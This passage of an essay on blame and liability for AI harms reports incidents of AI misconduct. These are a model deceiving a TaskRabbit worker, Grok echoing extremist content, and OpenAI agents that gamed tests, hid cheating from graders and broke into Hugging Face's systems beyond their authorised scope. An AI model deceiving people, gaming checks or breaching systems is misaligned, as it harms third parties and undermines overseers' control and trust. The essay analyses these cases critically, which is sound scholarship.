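Calderonio is right that people tend to overlook the human decisions behind what a machine does. He discusses a well-known test in which GPT-4 told a worker on the website TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots. The testers had suggested using TaskRabbit, and they prompted the model to reason when the worker asked whether it was a robot, though the story sounds as if the model thought up the deception by itself.

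Deciding to press the button is still not enough for blame, since a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect has also made a decision. Calderonio answers that an autonomous system's errors are foreseeable, but often this is true only in a general sense. Every driver knows that cars sometimes hit people, yet a careful driver whose brakes fail without warning is not to blame. Calderonio says his argument may narrow the gap without entirely closing it.

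#### Sharing responsibility, or accepting the gap

The philosopher Sven Nyholm suggested that we treat a person and an AI system as working together under the person's supervision, and apply what we already think about responsibility in joint projects. Köhler replies that current AI lacks the abilities needed to collaborate. He would treat it as an instrument, like a working animal. If a farmer's sheepdog bites a walker, we ask whether the farmer knew the dog was dangerous and whether he kept it under control, and we can answer without knowing what the dog was thinking. This is a better model than the start button because it considers how someone used the system as well as who started it.

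Baum and colleagues try to fill the gap with answerability. Suppose the head of the research group gave her AI agent sensible instructions and checked its work regularly, but the agent still leaked a manuscript in a way nobody could have foreseen. On Shoemaker's view she has nothing to answer for, because she had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against the leak. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity, when she chose her precautions. The colleague whose manuscript leaked can therefore ask her to explain those precautions, and if they were reasonable, she is not to blame. If the software failed to follow clear instructions, its provider has to answer too, but sharing this duty doesn't reduce it for either of them.

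This seems right, and it gives the colleague more than "the AI did it" does. But it leaves a gap in blame, since everyone involved may have a good answer. John Danaher argued in 2022 that some gaps are tolerable and even welcome, because letting a machine make a tragic choice can spare people a heavy moral burden. A doctor might be relieved not to choose which of two patients gets the last bed. A gap is much harder to tolerate when a company could have prevented it by checking what its system was doing.

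### What the makers knew

The makers of an AI system are not necessarily to blame just because the system has an excuse or was never open to blame. Of the three developers with identical assistants, Anna is clearly to blame and Ben is to blame for knowingly taking a risk, but Carla, who tested hers carefully, may not be to blame at all.

Most real systems have many makers, who know different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The software had errors, but the makers had also tested it badly, exaggerated its reliability and followed up accident reports poorly. One operator ignored the warnings because the machine constantly displayed cryptic messages, most of them unrelated to safety. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed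 the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of many hands, but it doesn't show that everyone was blameless. The operator's excuse would not help a manager who had read the accident reports and done nothing.

What counts as neglect also changes with experience. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a self-copying program that spread much faster than he expected. Worms were fairly new then, so he may have had some excuse, but a programmer who did the same today would have none.

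### Grok in 2025

In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and promised stricter checks. In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI apologised and blamed a software update, which it said was separate from the underlying language model and had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. Musk said Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please.

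xAI thus described the first incident as one person's misconduct and the second as a fault, while Musk's remark describes a disposition. The first explanation does not clear the company. If one employee could change what a chatbot told millions of people without anyone checking, other people had neglected something too.

The second explanation is a little like a person's excuse that they weren't acting like themselves. But xAI also acknowledged that the update had included instructions to match the tone of users' posts and not to worry about offending people. This was not simply a bug, because Grok largely followed instructions that somebody had written, even if nobody wanted the result. And a model that praises Hitler when told to match the tone of a post is disposed to do so in those conditions, whatever software surrounds it.

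### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, and the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

Several people said early on that nobody had meant any harm. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Delangue was talking about the company and Carreira about the software, and both may be right. But a lack of malice excuses neither, just as it does not excuse Travis, the taxi driver who ran a man over to save time.

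Fortune also suggested that the models may not have thought of their actions as cheating. A technical report OpenAI published in August makes this less likely. OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders and said so very explicitly in their written reasoning, though it found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. An agent that hides what it did has at least some representation of a rule against it, but this doesn't show that it understood why breaking into another company's systems was wrong.

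#### A trained-in disposition

OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended" and a by-product of trying to solve the test, and traces them to training. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for success. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident, as did probing the surrounding computer systems when the proper tools were missing or broken. The agents therefore resemble the payments assistant that acquired its preference for commission by accident.

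The test itself brought out this tendency. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and some of them may have been impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. An impossible task excuses an agent for failing, but not for breaking into somebody else's systems, just as HAL's conflicting orders did not excuse it for killing the crew.

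OpenAI later measured how often a model would attack computer systems during the test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This suggests that the agents could have behaved much better in other conditions. It also draws attention to the people who chose the test conditions, since OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do.

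#### The warnings

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the main attack, which took place between 11 and 13 July.

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nobody shut the agents down |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
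| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of a shared internal service | Staff took the service offline and added protections, and testing resumed on 7 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says more mildly that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. This is fair to the on-call staff if they could not have known in June what the agents would do in July. But staff discovered at the time that agents had reached the internet without permission and had taken control of an internal service, so neither discovery required hindsight.

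OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. If so, perhaps no one person knew enough to be seriously to blame for letting the tests continue. The company could still be to blame for a reporting system that did not get one team's discovery to the people who needed it.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to describing the agents as rogue. They argue that a model's behaviour is simply the result of human decisions, and that investigators who start from that behaviour risk making the company's defence for it. They note that OpenAI found one version of the model still running on 29 July, nine weeks after the first warning.

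Their advice to begin with the company's decisions is good. It does not depend on their claim that the agents had no intentions or knowledge of their own, since OpenAI could be fully to blame even if its agents were too. The agents' disposition also counts against the company, because OpenAI's training rewarded it.

#### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over this and other incidents. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment. The state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes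 that OpenAI reported these cases itself, that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has yet ruled on the claims.

Blame depends more on when OpenAI learned of the incidents than on how many there were. The complaint says, for instance, that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. If OpenAI knew about this before July, it had another reason to stop the tests. If it found out only when it searched its records in August, the incident shows that its monitoring was poor, but not that it ignored a warning.

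OpenAI said in a statement that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). This is a weak defence, because a company has less excuse for not guarding against a danger that is well known in its industry. However, Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents only after the Hugging Face attack, so those disclosures could not have warned OpenAI.

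California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. If that is true, OpenAI could not use its leaders' ignorance as an excuse, because it would have helped cause that ignorance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI later responded to its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If California is right, OpenAI failed to answer for the harm, which would be a separate wrong even if nobody could have foreseen the attack.

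### Misconfigured tests and a shelved model

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also found that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic attributed its incidents, in which models breached three organisations, to misconfigured tests. Misconfiguring a test is a human error, but it might also give the models an ordinary excuse. Suppose someone tells a model that every computer it can reach is part of the exercise, but a mistake in the settings connects it to a real company. If the model attacks that company because it believes what it was told, it has the same kind of excuse as a nurse who injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the vial.

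The excuse would be weaker if the model carried on after seeing signs that the company was real. It also would not reduce the blame on the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since they went outside the test environment to look for the answers. Whoever set up the test would be to blame for a careless mistake, whether or not the model had an excuse.

OpenAI described a disposition in GPT-6.1 Astra before the model could harm the public, and shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Once OpenAI knew this, it was in Ben's position, and it would have been much more to blame for a harmful release than a developer who had tested carefully and found nothing.

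### Liability without blame

Courts can often decide who should pay without deciding who deserves blame. In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the defendant did not take reasonable care, but strict liability removes that requirement. If a kettle has a manufacturing defect and scalds someone, its maker may have to pay for the injury even if its inspections were excellent. This rule can be justified without assuming that the maker did anything wrong. The maker can spread the cost over all its customers, while the injured person would otherwise bear it alone, and the rule gives makers a reason to produce safer kettles.

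PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT has ten counts, including both negligence and strict liability. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state accuses them of ignoring safety warnings and releasing a product they knew was harmful. They are to blame if that accusation is true, but the strict liability claim might succeed even if it is false.

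#### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes either point excessively hard to prove, a court may presume it when it is likely enough.

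A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect, and courts can take into account its ability to keep learning after it is sold. An assistant that injures people may therefore be equally defective whether the cause is a coding error or a disposition it learned in training, even though that difference can matter a great deal to whether an AI has an excuse.

A maker can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Showing that it tried hard to find the defect is not enough. Carla's month of careful testing might therefore clear her of blame without protecting her company from a claim.

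The directive also leaves out many kinds of harm. Only individuals can claim under it, and it covers injury, damage to personal property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. If the payments case happened in an EU country, the care home could not use the directive to claim for its locked-up £60,000. A resident injured because of the move might have a claim if she could connect her injury to the software. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive either, because it is a company. It is also doubtful that the model mainly responsible for the attack had reached the market, because it was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

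#### California's rule about autonomy

California's AB 316, a law in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that they are not liable because the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI wrote in August that highly capable agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". That may be accurate, but the law would bar a company from using it as a defence against someone its agents had harmed.

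AB 316 in effect prevents developers from avoiding responsibility just because their system acted on its own. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that their system did not cause it, or that someone else was partly at fault. This is a sensible way to treat the responsibility gap, because autonomy alone does not show that a harm was unforeseeable. The law also does not require a court to decide whether the AI was to blame.

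### Whether a developer may blame its own model

OpenAI writes that its agents looked to "cheat" and made "deception attempts", which would be accusations if they were about a person. But if an OpenAI engineer were angry with the agents for cheating, someone could reply in the agents' defence that OpenAI had rewarded them for it. Even if the agents were blameworthy, the company would have little standing to blame them.

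OpenAI may well lose its standing even on Todd's narrow view of what removes it, because its involvement was wrong if it was careless about what it rewarded or about the warnings. Anna loses hers more obviously, because she wanted the transfers. Carla's case is harder because she did nothing wrong. She might feel let down by her assistant, as a parent might by a son who steals despite an honest upbringing. But the son presumably had some part in becoming a thief, whereas everything the assistant cares about came from the training Carla gave it. If she reproached it for caring too little about clients, it could fairly reply that it had nowhere else to learn to care more.

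Unlike OpenAI, Hugging Face did not train the agents that harmed it, so as a victim it has standing to blame them, if they can be blamed at all. The care home's staff were in the same position with the designed clerk.

A developer that lacks the standing to blame its model can still retrain it, switch it off, or say that it has a dangerous tendency, because none of these is a way of blaming it. A father who taught his son to lie is in no position to scold him for it, but he can still warn a friend who is about to lend the son money. Similarly, a developer that knows its model tends to exceed its authority should warn its customers, even if the tendency is entirely the developer's fault.
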